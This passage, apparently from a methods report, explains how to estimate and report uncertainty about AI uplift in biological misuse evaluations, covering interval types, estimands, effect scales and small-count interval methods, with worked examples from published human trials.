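# Reporting uncertainty about AI uplift in misuse evaluations

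## What uplift is and why a single number misleads

A misuse evaluation tests how much an AI model could help a person do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and governments and independent researchers run others. The tests take four main forms. In a trial with human participants, researchers give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups do on a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model works through alone, usually with automatic scoring. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful output from the model. In expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists to estimate an uncertain quantity, such as the share of novices who would complete a laboratory procedure.

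Trials are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring what the model adds to a person's ability. Benchmarks test the model without a user. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what the same people could have done with a search engine. Expert forecasts can be far off. In a survey that accompanied one laboratory trial, specialists and practised forecasters expected 12% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and 27% to succeed with AI models as well. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

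### Uplift, treatment and control

Uplift is the change in a person's performance on a task caused by access to an AI model, relative to a stated comparison such as internet access alone. In a trial, the treatment arm gets the model and the control arm works under the comparison condition. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two arms. The 77 people in the treatment arm had the internet and current AI models, and the 76 in the control arm had only the internet. Both arms spent eight weeks on the same laboratory tasks. Because assignment was random, a large enough difference between the arms is evidence that the models affected performance.

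It is hard to keep AI out of the control arm. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and participants can use a commercial chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists both problems and mentions developers who try to avoid them by limiting the control arm to "2023 level online resources". Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but 4 of the 76 control participants still reported occasional use. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

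Researchers also disagree about the word itself. "Uplift" suggests a gain, but a model can also have no effect or slow people down, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". It also records that OpenAI has used "uplift" for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion too poorly defined to measure easily. Its remedy is to record success at many points along a procedure instead of giving a single verdict on whether uplift occurred. This criticism is fair when a study reports only "40% uplift", but much weaker when the study also names the people, the task, the model, the comparison and the outcome. This report uses "uplift" for changes in either direction.

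### Two evaluations with the same estimate

Uplift matters to a developer mainly because of capability thresholds, the levels of model capability at which the developer has committed to stronger safeguards. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now have legal duties as well as these voluntary commitments: the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and laws in New York and California require public reporting of them. Most thresholds are stated in words rather than numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI on "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and Anthropic on models that "significantly help" someone deploy a weapon. Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that decision requires more than a best estimate of its uplift.

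In a hypothetical case, two teams evaluate the same model and each estimates a 1.4-fold uplift, meaning that people with the model succeed 1.4 times as often as people without it (the risk ratio). One team reports a range of 1.3 to 1.5, and the other reports 0.7 to 2.6. The developer must act if uplift exceeds 2, and only the second team's range extends above that threshold.

Both results have a point estimate of 1.4×. The narrow range lies well below the threshold of 2, so the developer can carry on if the study was sound. The wide range is compatible with a model that makes people worse at the task and with one that has passed the threshold. If the wide range holds 95% of the probability, and that probability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a common approximation for ratios), then about 12% of the probability lies above 2. A one-in-eight chance of having crossed a safety threshold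 is not a clean result, but a summary table that listed only "1.4×" would omit it and make the two results look like a successful replication.

The two ranges differ mostly because of how many people took part. If 20% of the control arm and 28% of the treatment arm succeed, a standard large-sample formula gives the wide range with about 60 people per arm and the narrow one with about 5,000. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the researchers who ran them. Those studies had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000 in total, so real evaluations will usually produce something closer to the wide range.

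The main outcome in the trial by Hong and colleagues was completion of three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people managed with AI access and 5 of 76 managed without it. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. For the same outcome, a statistical model that pooled evidence across all five tasks in the trial gave a ratio of 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. Both estimates are defensible, but someone who saw only the first would conclude that AI access hurt slightly, and someone who saw only the second would conclude that it helped. The second range lies entirely within the first. For a "typical" task of this kind, the pooled model gave 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

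"No significant difference" is no better as a summary, because a trial can miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. The estimated odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. Odds ratios run higher than ratios of success rates, but at a 5% baseline the lower end still converts to a success-rate ratio of roughly 2.4. If the threshold for this task were 2, the whole range would lie above it. Answering questions on a screen is a different task from working at a laboratory bench, so this result does not contradict the laboratory result.

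### Three kinds of interval

So far "range" has meant several different things. Statisticians compute at least three kinds of interval, and a reader who mistakes one for another can draw the wrong conclusion even when the calculation is correct.

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. Suppose a hundred teams run the same uplift trial on fresh participants and each computes a 95% confidence interval. About 95 of the intervals will contain the true uplift, but no team can tell from its own data whether its interval is one of them.

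Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the true value. Nominal coverage is the figure the analyst claims, say 95%, and actual coverage is what the procedure achieves, which might be only 88% in simulated trials. The two agree only when the assumptions behind the calculation hold. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that these include assumptions about how the study was conducted, for instance that nobody chose the analysis after seeing which one gave the result they preferred.

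The interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is a 95% confidence interval, which means that about 95% of intervals computed this way over many studies would contain the true ratio. Once a team has its data, its particular interval either contains the true ratio or does not. The theory assigns this no probability between 0 and 1, so the true ratio can't be said to have a 95% probability of lying between 0.24 and 2.62.

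*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the distinction with an absurd procedure for estimating a population's average from two observations. If the first observation is larger than the second, the procedure reports an interval that contains every number. Otherwise it reports an empty interval. The procedure has exactly 50% coverage, so it produces valid 50% confidence intervals, yet anyone who looks at the result knows for certain whether it contains the average. Intervals from real trials don't fail this visibly, but it is just as invalid to infer from "the procedure works 95% of the time" that "this result is 95% likely to be right". Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether one could make that inference and replied that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

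Few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one of them, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. More experienced people did no better. Other researchers have criticised that questionnaire, though later studies in Spain and China also found high error rates. Anyone who writes an uplift report should assume that most readers will mistake its confidence interval for a probability.

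A credible interval has the meaning those readers want. Given the data, a model and a prior, it contains the quantity with a stated probability. The prior is a probability distribution for the quantity before the data come in. The pooled range of 0.74 to 2.62 is a credible interval, and the same analysis gave an 85.5% probability that the ratio exceeds 1. A developer can use such an analysis to calculate the probability that uplift exceeds 2, but the result depends partly on the prior, which another analyst may reject.

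*Challenges and Opportunities for Bayesian Statistics in Proteomics* points out that many different ranges can hold 95% of the same probability distribution. A report therefore has to state which one it gives. The usual choice is an equal-tailed interval, which leaves the same probability below it as above it, or 2.5% on each side for a 95% interval.

A safety decision may depend only on how high uplift could be. An upper bound is a value that uplift does not exceed, with a stated probability. A 95% upper bound of 2.4 leaves a 5% probability that uplift is higher and sets no limit on how low it might be. People easily confuse this with the top of a two-sided interval. Hong and colleagues call 2.62 a "95% credible upper bound", but it is the upper end of their two-sided 95% interval. If that interval is equal-tailed, only 2.5% of the probability lies above 2.62, which makes it a 97.5% upper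 bound. The 95% upper bound would be near 2.4, by the same bell-curve approximation as before. The mislabelled figure is cautious because it is higher than the 95% bound, but it would mislead anyone comparing it with a true 95% bound from another study.

A prediction interval is a range for an outcome not yet observed, such as the result of a future trial or task. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, use it to work out what to expect from a replication. It is wider than a confidence interval because it includes the sampling error of both the old study and the new one. If the team with the wide range repeated its evaluation with the same number of people, the 95% prediction interval for the new estimate would run from about 0.5 to 3.4. A second estimate of 3 would therefore not be very surprising, and it would not prove that the model had changed. Greenland and colleagues note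 that, under ideal conditions, a 95% confidence interval contains the estimate from an identical second study only 83% of the time.

### Right more often, useful less often

The width of an interval is the distance between its ends on a stated scale. In the invented pair, the widths are 0.2 and 1.9 on the ratio scale. Greenland and colleagues treat width as the direct measure of precision whenever the statistical model is correct. Morey and colleagues call that a fallacy. They imagine two researchers who split 50 participants at random into halves and get 52 ± 2 and 53 ± 4. The halves deserve equal weight, since the combined estimate must be 52.5, and one interval is narrower only by luck. Both positions seem right within limits. Trials with 60 and 5,000 people per arm will reliably differ in width, but a modest difference in width between two small trials may be due to chance.

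The width of the interval also creates the main conflict in reporting uplift. A wider interval is more likely to contain the true value but is less useful. An estimate that uplift lies between zero and a million is almost certainly correct, but no developer can act on it. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.

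Statisticians often handle the conflict by putting coverage first. For example, *Estimating Country-Specific Incidence Rates of Rare Cancers* compares methods by requiring an interval to reach its nominal coverage and only then looking at which method gives the narrowest. This rule helps to choose between methods once somebody has fixed the nominal level, but it doesn't help to choose the level, which can decide the outcome. With the same data and bell-curve approximation as before, the wide evaluation's interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.2 at the 99% level, but from about 1.1 to 1.7 at the 50% level, comfortably under the threshold of 2. A developer who reported only the 50% interval would seem to have good news, even though the probability of exceeding the threshold would still be 12%.

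## Choosing the quantity the interval describes

To interpret an interval, readers need to know which true value it is meant to contain. There are several candidates in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt, a risk ratio of 3. Within two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had finished, a ratio of 1.33. A chemical test then confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it, a ratio of 1.5.

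These ratios are all correct, but they measure different things about the same ten people, and each would need its own interval. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is designed to estimate.

Drug regulators have a standard procedure for choosing the estimand, the quantity to be estimated. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) is the US edition of a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug-trial rules between countries. It says researchers should settle the question first, then the estimand, then the method of analysis, and should not let the method or the available data determine the estimand. At Los Alamos, an analyst who picked the outcome after seeing the results could have reported either a threefold or a 1.3-fold uplift.

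### The five parts of an estimand

Drury et al. (2025), in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference*, list five parts of an estimand: population, treatments, endpoint, summary measure and intercurrent events. The endpoint is the outcome that researchers record for each person. The summary measure turns those outcomes into one comparison, such as a risk ratio. Intercurrent events, such as a participant giving up, happen after the trial starts and change what the outcome means or whether it exists.

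*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers drop the phrase "human uplift study" and name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual (what people would otherwise have used). This is a clear improvement, but it leaves two of the five parts open, the summary measure and the intercurrent events, and both can change the result a great deal.

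Describing the population as "novices" is rarely specific enough. The Los Alamos participants had never worked in a laboratory, but they were employees of a national research institution. Other studies recruit people who know no biology but have tested language models for a living, and may get more out of a model than most novices would.

The outcome can be full completion, partial progress or time to completion. Full completion is closest to the harm that worries developers, but few novices complete a hard task, so it yields little data. Partial progress yields more data but is less closely linked to harm, because a model can help people complete more steps without increasing the number who finish. Time to completion exists only for people who finish, so if a model enables slower people to finish, the average can rise even though the model helped. Measuring the share of people who finish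 by a fixed deadline avoids this problem.

Task difficulty also limits how high the ratio can go. Three of the five Los Alamos control participants finished within two attempts, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.67 even if everyone with the model had finished. A developer with a threshold of 2 would have learned nothing from a ratio below 2, because no model could have reached the threshold.

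Uplift can be measured against the internet alone, to show what AI adds to it, or against an earlier model, to show what a new release adds to the AI people already have. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate published evaluations, including one in which Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. The ratio of assisted to unassisted performance was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. If all three share a control group, Opus 4's uplift over Sonnet 3.7 is 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.7. A developer who compared each release only with the one before it could miss a large cumulative change, since four successive improvements by a factor of 1.3 multiply to a factor of almost 2.9.

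The estimand should also specify the model version and the state of its safeguards. A trial with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user can obtain, while a trial with them off comes closer to measuring what someone could obtain after defeating them. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety classifiers for their laboratory trial, so their interval applies to a configuration that was not available to the public.

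### People who quit, cheat or meet a refusal

How the analyst treats dropouts can determine whether a study finds uplift. Suppose 8 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 succeed without it, but half the control arm gave up in frustration and nobody in the treatment arm did. If quitting counts as failure, the success rates are 20% and 10%, a ratio of 2. If the analyst excludes the people who quit, the control rate becomes 4 of 20, also 20%, and the estimated uplift is zero.

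The FDA describes five strategies for such events. A composite strategy builds the event into the outcome, so that quitting counts as failure. A treatment-policy strategy compares the arms as assigned, whatever people did afterwards, and so measures the effect of offering someone the model. A hypothetical strategy estimates what would have happened without the event, for example if no control participant had opened a chatbot at home. A while-on-treatment strategy uses each person's progress up to the event. A principal-stratum strategy narrows the population to one type of person, such as those who would persist whether or not they had the model. Dropping the quitters does not isolate that group, because the people who persist with a model's help may be weaker on average than those who persist without it.

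The guideline also distinguishes between people who stop the treatment and people who leave the study. A participant who stops consulting the model but keeps working still produces a result. When a participant leaves the study, the analyst has to make an assumption about the missing result.

Participants who ignore their assignment usually make the arms of a trial look more alike, which shrinks the treatment-policy estimate. This makes the estimate cautious when a drug company wants to prove a benefit, but it favors a developer who wants to show that uplift is small, because control participants who secretly use a chatbot make the model look safer. The FDA warns of the same problem in trials meant to show that two drugs are equivalent. A safety report that relies on a treatment-policy estimate should therefore add a hypothetical estimate that corrects for AI use in the control arm.

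### The same result on three scales

In the example with 8 and 4 successes, the risk difference is 20% minus 10%, or 10 percentage points. The risk ratio is 20% divided by 10%, or 2. The odds ratio uses odds, which are successes divided by failures, so it is 8/32 divided by 4/36, or 2.25.

Suppose 2 people in 1,000 succeed with the model and 1 in 1,000 without it. The risk ratio is still 2 and the odds ratio is almost exactly 2, but the risk difference has fallen to 0.1 percentage points. For every 1,000 people who try, the model adds 100 successes in the first case and one in the second. If a report gives only "2×", readers can't tell these cases apart.

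Ratios also become unstable when the control rate is near zero. In the following table, the treatment arm stays at 8 successes out of 40 while the number of control successes falls by one at a time.

| Control successes (of 40) | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 12.5 points | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 15 points | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 17.5 points | 8.0 | 9.75 |
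| 0 | 20 points | undefined | undefined |

Each success lost from the control group changes the risk difference by the same 2.5 percentage points. The risk ratio changes by 0.7 at first and later by 4, so one control participant's failure can double the reported ratio. If the control group has no successes, the ratio is undefined.

Odds ratios need the most care. They are common because logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly. They are close to risk ratios when success is rare, but at success rates of 80% and 40%, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 6. The simplest way to prevent misreading is to print the success rate in each arm beside any ratio.

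Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless propose the ratio as the primary measure of uplift. Their framework tests people with only ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Uplift is the score of people with the AI divided by the score of people without it. A second ratio divides the score of people with the AI by the higher of the other two scores, to test whether the person and the model do better together than either does alone. They also propose fitting a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, because human trials take months and new models arrive faster than that.

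They go too far in arguing that a ratio, because it has no units, can be compared across tasks and studies whether the underlying measure is accuracy, speed or a quality score. On a quality scale from 1 to 5, a rise from 2 to 4 is a ratio of 2. If the graders had numbered the same five grades from 0 to 4, the rise would be from 1 to 3, a ratio of 3. Even for success rates, the number of extra successes can differ a hundredfold between two equal ratios, as above. The table of past evaluations lists ratios for task scores, "viability" scores and accuracy in one column, as though they measured the same thing. The proposed regression would have the same problem unless every trial behind it shared an estimand.

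When unassisted people score zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest scrutiny. This is sound if people truly cannot do the task unaided, but a small trial can't establish that. A control arm of 40 would contain no successes about 13% of the time if 5% of people could succeed without the model, and about 45% of the time if 2% could. The risk difference stays finite even when the control arm has no successes, which makes it the better primary measure for hard tasks.

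### An odds ratio of 4.16

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and academic colleagues, shows how much detail one uplift figure can leave out. Its 57 participants were in two groups. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered short questions over two months, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, and each worked either with AI models or with only the internet.

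The questions came from eight benchmarks, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. People in the treatment condition could combine several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and 11% of participants used it. The commercial safeguards stayed on, but 89.6% of participants with model access gave no sign in free-text comments of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than answers to a direct question would have been.

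The abstract describes the overall gain as "4.16× more accurate", but the results section labels the interval around that figure as an odds ratio interval. With a baseline of exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to accuracy of about 18%. The ratio of accuracies is then about 3.6, with a range of 2.4 to 5.3, which is still a large uplift.

The average also covers very different tasks. On a virology troubleshooting test, the mean score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, a ratio of 5.4. On a test about human pathogens, it rose from 0.104 to 0.413, a ratio of 4. On one coding task, nobody in either condition scored above zero, so no ratio exists. On the longest exercise, people with the models scored slightly lower than people without them, at 0.534 against 0.582. The researchers suspect this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, which left less for the models to find. If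 they are right, giving the control group that paper removed the uplift. A different mix of benchmarks would have given a different overall figure, so the mix is part of the estimand.

Novices with models also beat specialists on three of the four benchmarks that had specialist scores. The specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had at least 90 minutes for the same kind of question, so the two groups differed in time limit as well as skill.

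The Los Alamos pilot, which took place in a physical laboratory, differs from the computer-based study in every part of the estimand. Comparing the pilot's result with the computer-based study's 4.16 therefore can't show that models help with knowledge but not with practical work, though that may be true.

| | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* |
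|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 mostly non-scientists and 47 people with scientific training | 10 laboratory employees without bench experience |
| Treatments | Several models against the internet | One model and the internet against the internet |
| Endpoint | Score on questions and coding tasks | Completion of a physical procedure |
| Summary measure | Odds ratio | Counts of people who passed each stage |
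| Intercurrent events | Possible AI use outside the study platform | Expert help for people who got stuck, then a second attempt |

Converting the odds ratio to a risk ratio fixes only one row. The endpoint is the hardest to reconcile, because a laboratory procedure involves many steps and an answer only one. If a model raised the success rate of each of ten independent steps from 60% to 80%, a ratio of 1.33, the share of people who completed all ten would rise from 0.6% to 10.7%, a ratio of about 18. If nobody could do one of the steps because it needed manual skill that no model supplied, the share would stay at zero. No fixed formula converts uplift in answers into uplift in laboratory work, and the researchers call the transfer an open question.

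### The case against a single test

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls uplift poorly defined but argues that the idea becomes clearer within a threat model, a description of who the attacker is and what they want. For an unskilled person who wants to cause a disturbance, the right outcome to measure might be whether they finish with limited supplies. For someone who wants to poison a particular victim, it might be how much they produce. People differ so much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are so hard to measure, that formal hypothesis tests make little sense. The pilot's organisers would record success at each stage, the number and type of mistakes, and how people use the model. They add that nobody currently uses these studies for a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer.

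The point about threat models is right, and it is the best reason to write down an estimand. Rejecting yes-or-no tests is also reasonable for a trial with five people per arm. That doesn't mean researchers should stop estimating the size of the effect, because they can use an interval to report a small, noisy trial honestly without declaring whether uplift occurred. The claim about decisions is the weakest, because capability thresholds require a go/no-go decision.

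Two of the pilot's design recommendations affect the choice of estimand. The first is to use tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, since an easy task leaves no room for uplift. This is sensible, but it pushes the control rate towards zero, where the risk ratio becomes unstable, so a study that follows the advice should report a risk difference.

The second is to divide the procedure into segments that everyone attempts, including people who failed the previous one. In the pilot's first attempt, one of the five control participants failed on day one. On day two, one of the remaining four control participants passed, as did three of the five treatment participants. The day-two comparison therefore covers only people who passed day one, and the model may have affected who passed. If everyone starts each segment with working materials, each comparison covers the full groups.

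### Novices or skilled actors

Most uplift trials recruit novices, but some biosecurity commentators think this is the wrong group to test. Trained people know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. A threshold based on novice success would then be crossed too late. Two past cases give this argument some support. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that pursued biological and chemical weapons, had graduate degrees, and investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a senior biodefence researcher.

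Defenders of novice trials reply that far more potential attackers are novices than experts. If one person in a million wants to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million has 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs include only 0.2 on average. This calculation assumes that malice is equally common in both groups, which nobody has shown. Both sides need to know the risk difference, because the expected number of extra successes is the number of attackers multiplied by that difference. A gain of 0.01 percentage points among the 300 novices therefore adds as many expected successes as a gain of 15 points among the 0.2 experts. Calculating extra successes from a risk ratio also requires the control rate.

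A study can report a range for each group instead of choosing one. An average across groups can mislead. Suppose 90% of participants are novices, who succeed 2% of the time with or without the model, and 10% are skilled people, whose success rate rises from 20% to 50% with it. The overall rate rises from 3.8% to 6.8%, a ratio of 1.8. A developer whose threshold is a ratio of 2 would pass the model, even though it multiplied the skilled group's success rate by 2.5.

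Separate ranges are less precise because each rests on fewer people, and experts are scarce and differ widely from one another. One remedy is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the model and a matched task without it, and half of them use the model first. Each expert then serves as their own control. The two tasks must be equally difficult, and what experts learn from the first must not help much with the second.

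An attacker's determination may matter as much as their skill. The Scale AI and SecureBio study paid most of its short-question participants by the hour, with no reward for correct answers, and a real attacker might persist much longer. The Los Alamos pilot suggests, as a rule of thumb, a sample size of at least one divided by the probability that the attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the treatment arm needs at least 100 people, which the organisers consider enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. However, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 people would show such uplift.

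## Computing an interval when few participants succeed

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices in a physical laboratory, and only nine of their 153 participants achieved the main outcome. With so few successes, textbook formulas are unreliable, and better methods still give a wide interval. The trial is a good worked example because its counts are small enough to check by hand.

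### Four successes against five

Participants, most of them undergraduates, worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to find out which methods and materials to use. People in the treatment arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5. The staff who judged the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

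Before the trial began, the team registered success at all three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) as its primary outcome. It later cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the small amounts of material it had supplied made the original mark unrealistic. The analysts did not yet know who had used the models, so the change could not have been meant to favor one arm, but the results apply to the easier version of the task.

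The trial's risk ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) is based on 4 successes among the 77 people who had the models and 5 among the 76 who did not. The same counts give a risk difference of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −9.9 to +6.9.

The ratio interval excludes a tripling of the success rate, but not a doubling or a fall by three quarters. The trial is more informative about the difference in success rates. The team had planned for a gain of 21.6 points, which is far outside the difference interval. A gain of 15 points is outside it too. A co-author, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives that figure as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit behind the trial, claims "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large"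 means a gain of more than 7 points, but not if it means a doubling. The summary's range for uplift, 0.69 to 2.4, comes from the pooled model, not from the nine successes.

These figures count the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, a sixth of the participants, as failures. Without them, the result is 4 of 64 against 5 of 64, and the ratio interval is 0.24 to 2.64. This is almost the same as before because none of the 25 had succeeded, and when success is rare, the width of a ratio interval depends mainly on the number of successes. The trial's individual tasks show the same relationship between successes and interval width. In the table below, the last column is the upper end of each interval divided by the lower end.

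| Outcome | Successes, both arms | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 122 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 | 1.4 |
| Growing cells | 95 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 1.7 |
| Assembling DNA | 26 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | 4.0 |
| Producing virus | 23 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | 4.5 |
| Measuring RNA | 13 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | 7.8 |
| All three core tasks | 9 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 11 |

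All six rows come from the same 153 people. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the primary result. If two more people with the models had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

### An interval for one arm

The simplest interval for a success rate is the Wald interval. It assumes that the observed rate varies around the true rate in a bell curve and extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the observed rate. For a rate p among n people, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). If 4 of 77 people succeed, the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so the Wald interval is 5.2% ± 5.0 points, or 0.2% to 10.2%.

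The Wald interval has two problems when few participants succeed. First, it uses a symmetrical bell curve, although a rate of 5% has far more room above it than below. With 3 successes out of 77, for example, the interval extends below zero. Second, the formula uses the observed rate to estimate the standard deviation, so a rate that is low by chance makes the interval too narrow as well as too low.

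If the true success rate is 5% and an arm has 77 people, a nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true rate only about 90% of the time, and almost all the intervals that miss it fall below it. At a true rate of 2%, coverage drops to 79%, because there is a 21% chance that nobody succeeds, and the Wald interval then runs from zero to zero. When the interval describes how often people with a model succeed at something dangerous, these errors are in the wrong direction because they understate the risk.

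When few participants succeed, an interval based on the bell curve may need far more people than the 30 that many textbooks recommend. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, cites a guideline of (5.66 × skewness)² observations to keep a nominal 95% interval above 94% coverage. Skewness measures how lopsided the outcomes are, and for success or failure it equals (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. At the 18.8% success rate that the trial's designers expected without the models, the guideline gives 82 people, close to the size of each arm. At 6% it gives about 440.

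The Wilson interval corrects both faults. The analyst calculates the standard deviation that each candidate true rate would produce, and keeps the candidate if it lies within 1.96 of those standard deviations of the observed rate. A candidate of 12% has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so it is 1.8 standard deviations from the observed 5.2% and the interval includes it. The Wald interval excludes 12% because it uses a smaller standard deviation, 2.5 points.

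A formula gives both ends of the interval, so there is no need to test candidate rates one at a time. With x successes among n people, the middle of the interval is (x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) and the half-width is 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)/(n + 3.84). For 4 of 77, the middle is 7.3% and the half-width is 5.3 points, which gives an interval of 2.0% to 12.6%. For 5 of 76, the interval is 2.8% to 14.5%. When the true rate is 5%, intervals computed this way contain it about 94% of the time.

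### Combining the two arms

Subtracting the ends of one Wilson interval from the opposite ends of the other gives a difference of −12.5 to +9.8 points. This is too wide, because chance is unlikely to push both arms to their extremes at once. Newcombe's method instead takes the distance from each rate to the relevant end of its interval, adds the squares of the two distances, and takes the square root. For the lower end, the treatment rate is 3.2 points above the bottom of its interval and the control rate is 7.9 points below the top of its own. Since √(3.2² + 7.9²) is 8.5 and the observed difference is −1.4, the lower end is −1.4 − 8.5, or −9.9 points. For the upper end, the distances are 7.4 and 3.7, which combine to 8.3, so the upper end is +6.9 points.

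For the risk ratio, the textbook method works with the logarithm, which makes the distribution more symmetrical. The standard error of the log ratio is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65.

The 1/4 and the 1/5 account for nearly all of the standard error, so the number of successes matters much more than the number of participants. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 1.28. Converting back from logarithms means dividing and multiplying 0.79 by about 3.6, which gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.83.

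Hong and colleagues instead used the Koopman method, which applies Wilson's idea to a ratio. For each candidate ratio, the analyst finds the two success rates with that ratio that best fit the data, then measures how far the observed counts are from the counts expected under those rates. The candidate stays in the interval if the squared distance, in units of the expected variation, is at most 3.84 (1.96 squared).

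For a ratio of 2, the best-fitting success rates are 7.8% and 3.9%, which give expected counts of 6.0 and 2.9 people. The distance between these and the actual counts of 4 and 5 is 2.19, below the cutoff of 3.84, so the interval includes a doubling. For a ratio of 3, the expected counts are 6.6 and 2.2 and the distance is 4.88, so the interval excludes a tripling. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Part of the trial's write-up calls it exact, but the cutoff is a large-sample approximation, so the coverage is only approximately 95%.

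| Quantity | Estimate | Textbook formula | Wilson, Newcombe or Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with models | 5.2% | 0.2% to 10.2% | 2.0% to 12.6% |
| Success rate without | 6.6% | 1.0% to 12.2% | 2.8% to 14.5% |
| Risk difference, in points | −1.4 | −8.8 to +6.1 | −9.9 to +6.9 |
| Risk ratio | 0.79 | 0.22 to 2.83 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The textbook formula makes the model look safer than the better method does when estimating the difference, but slightly more dangerous when estimating the ratio. Since neither formula is always the more cautious one, a method is better chosen for its good coverage. The choice matters much less here than the shortage of successes, which makes all the intervals wide.

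Resampling, or bootstrapping, is a popular alternative to formulas. The analyst draws thousands of artificial datasets from the real one and looks at how much the estimate varies. But resampling can't add information to a dataset with only nine successes. Owen notes that one common version can give infinitely long intervals for small samples of counts. If an arm has no successes, every artificial copy of that arm has none either.

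### When nobody succeeds

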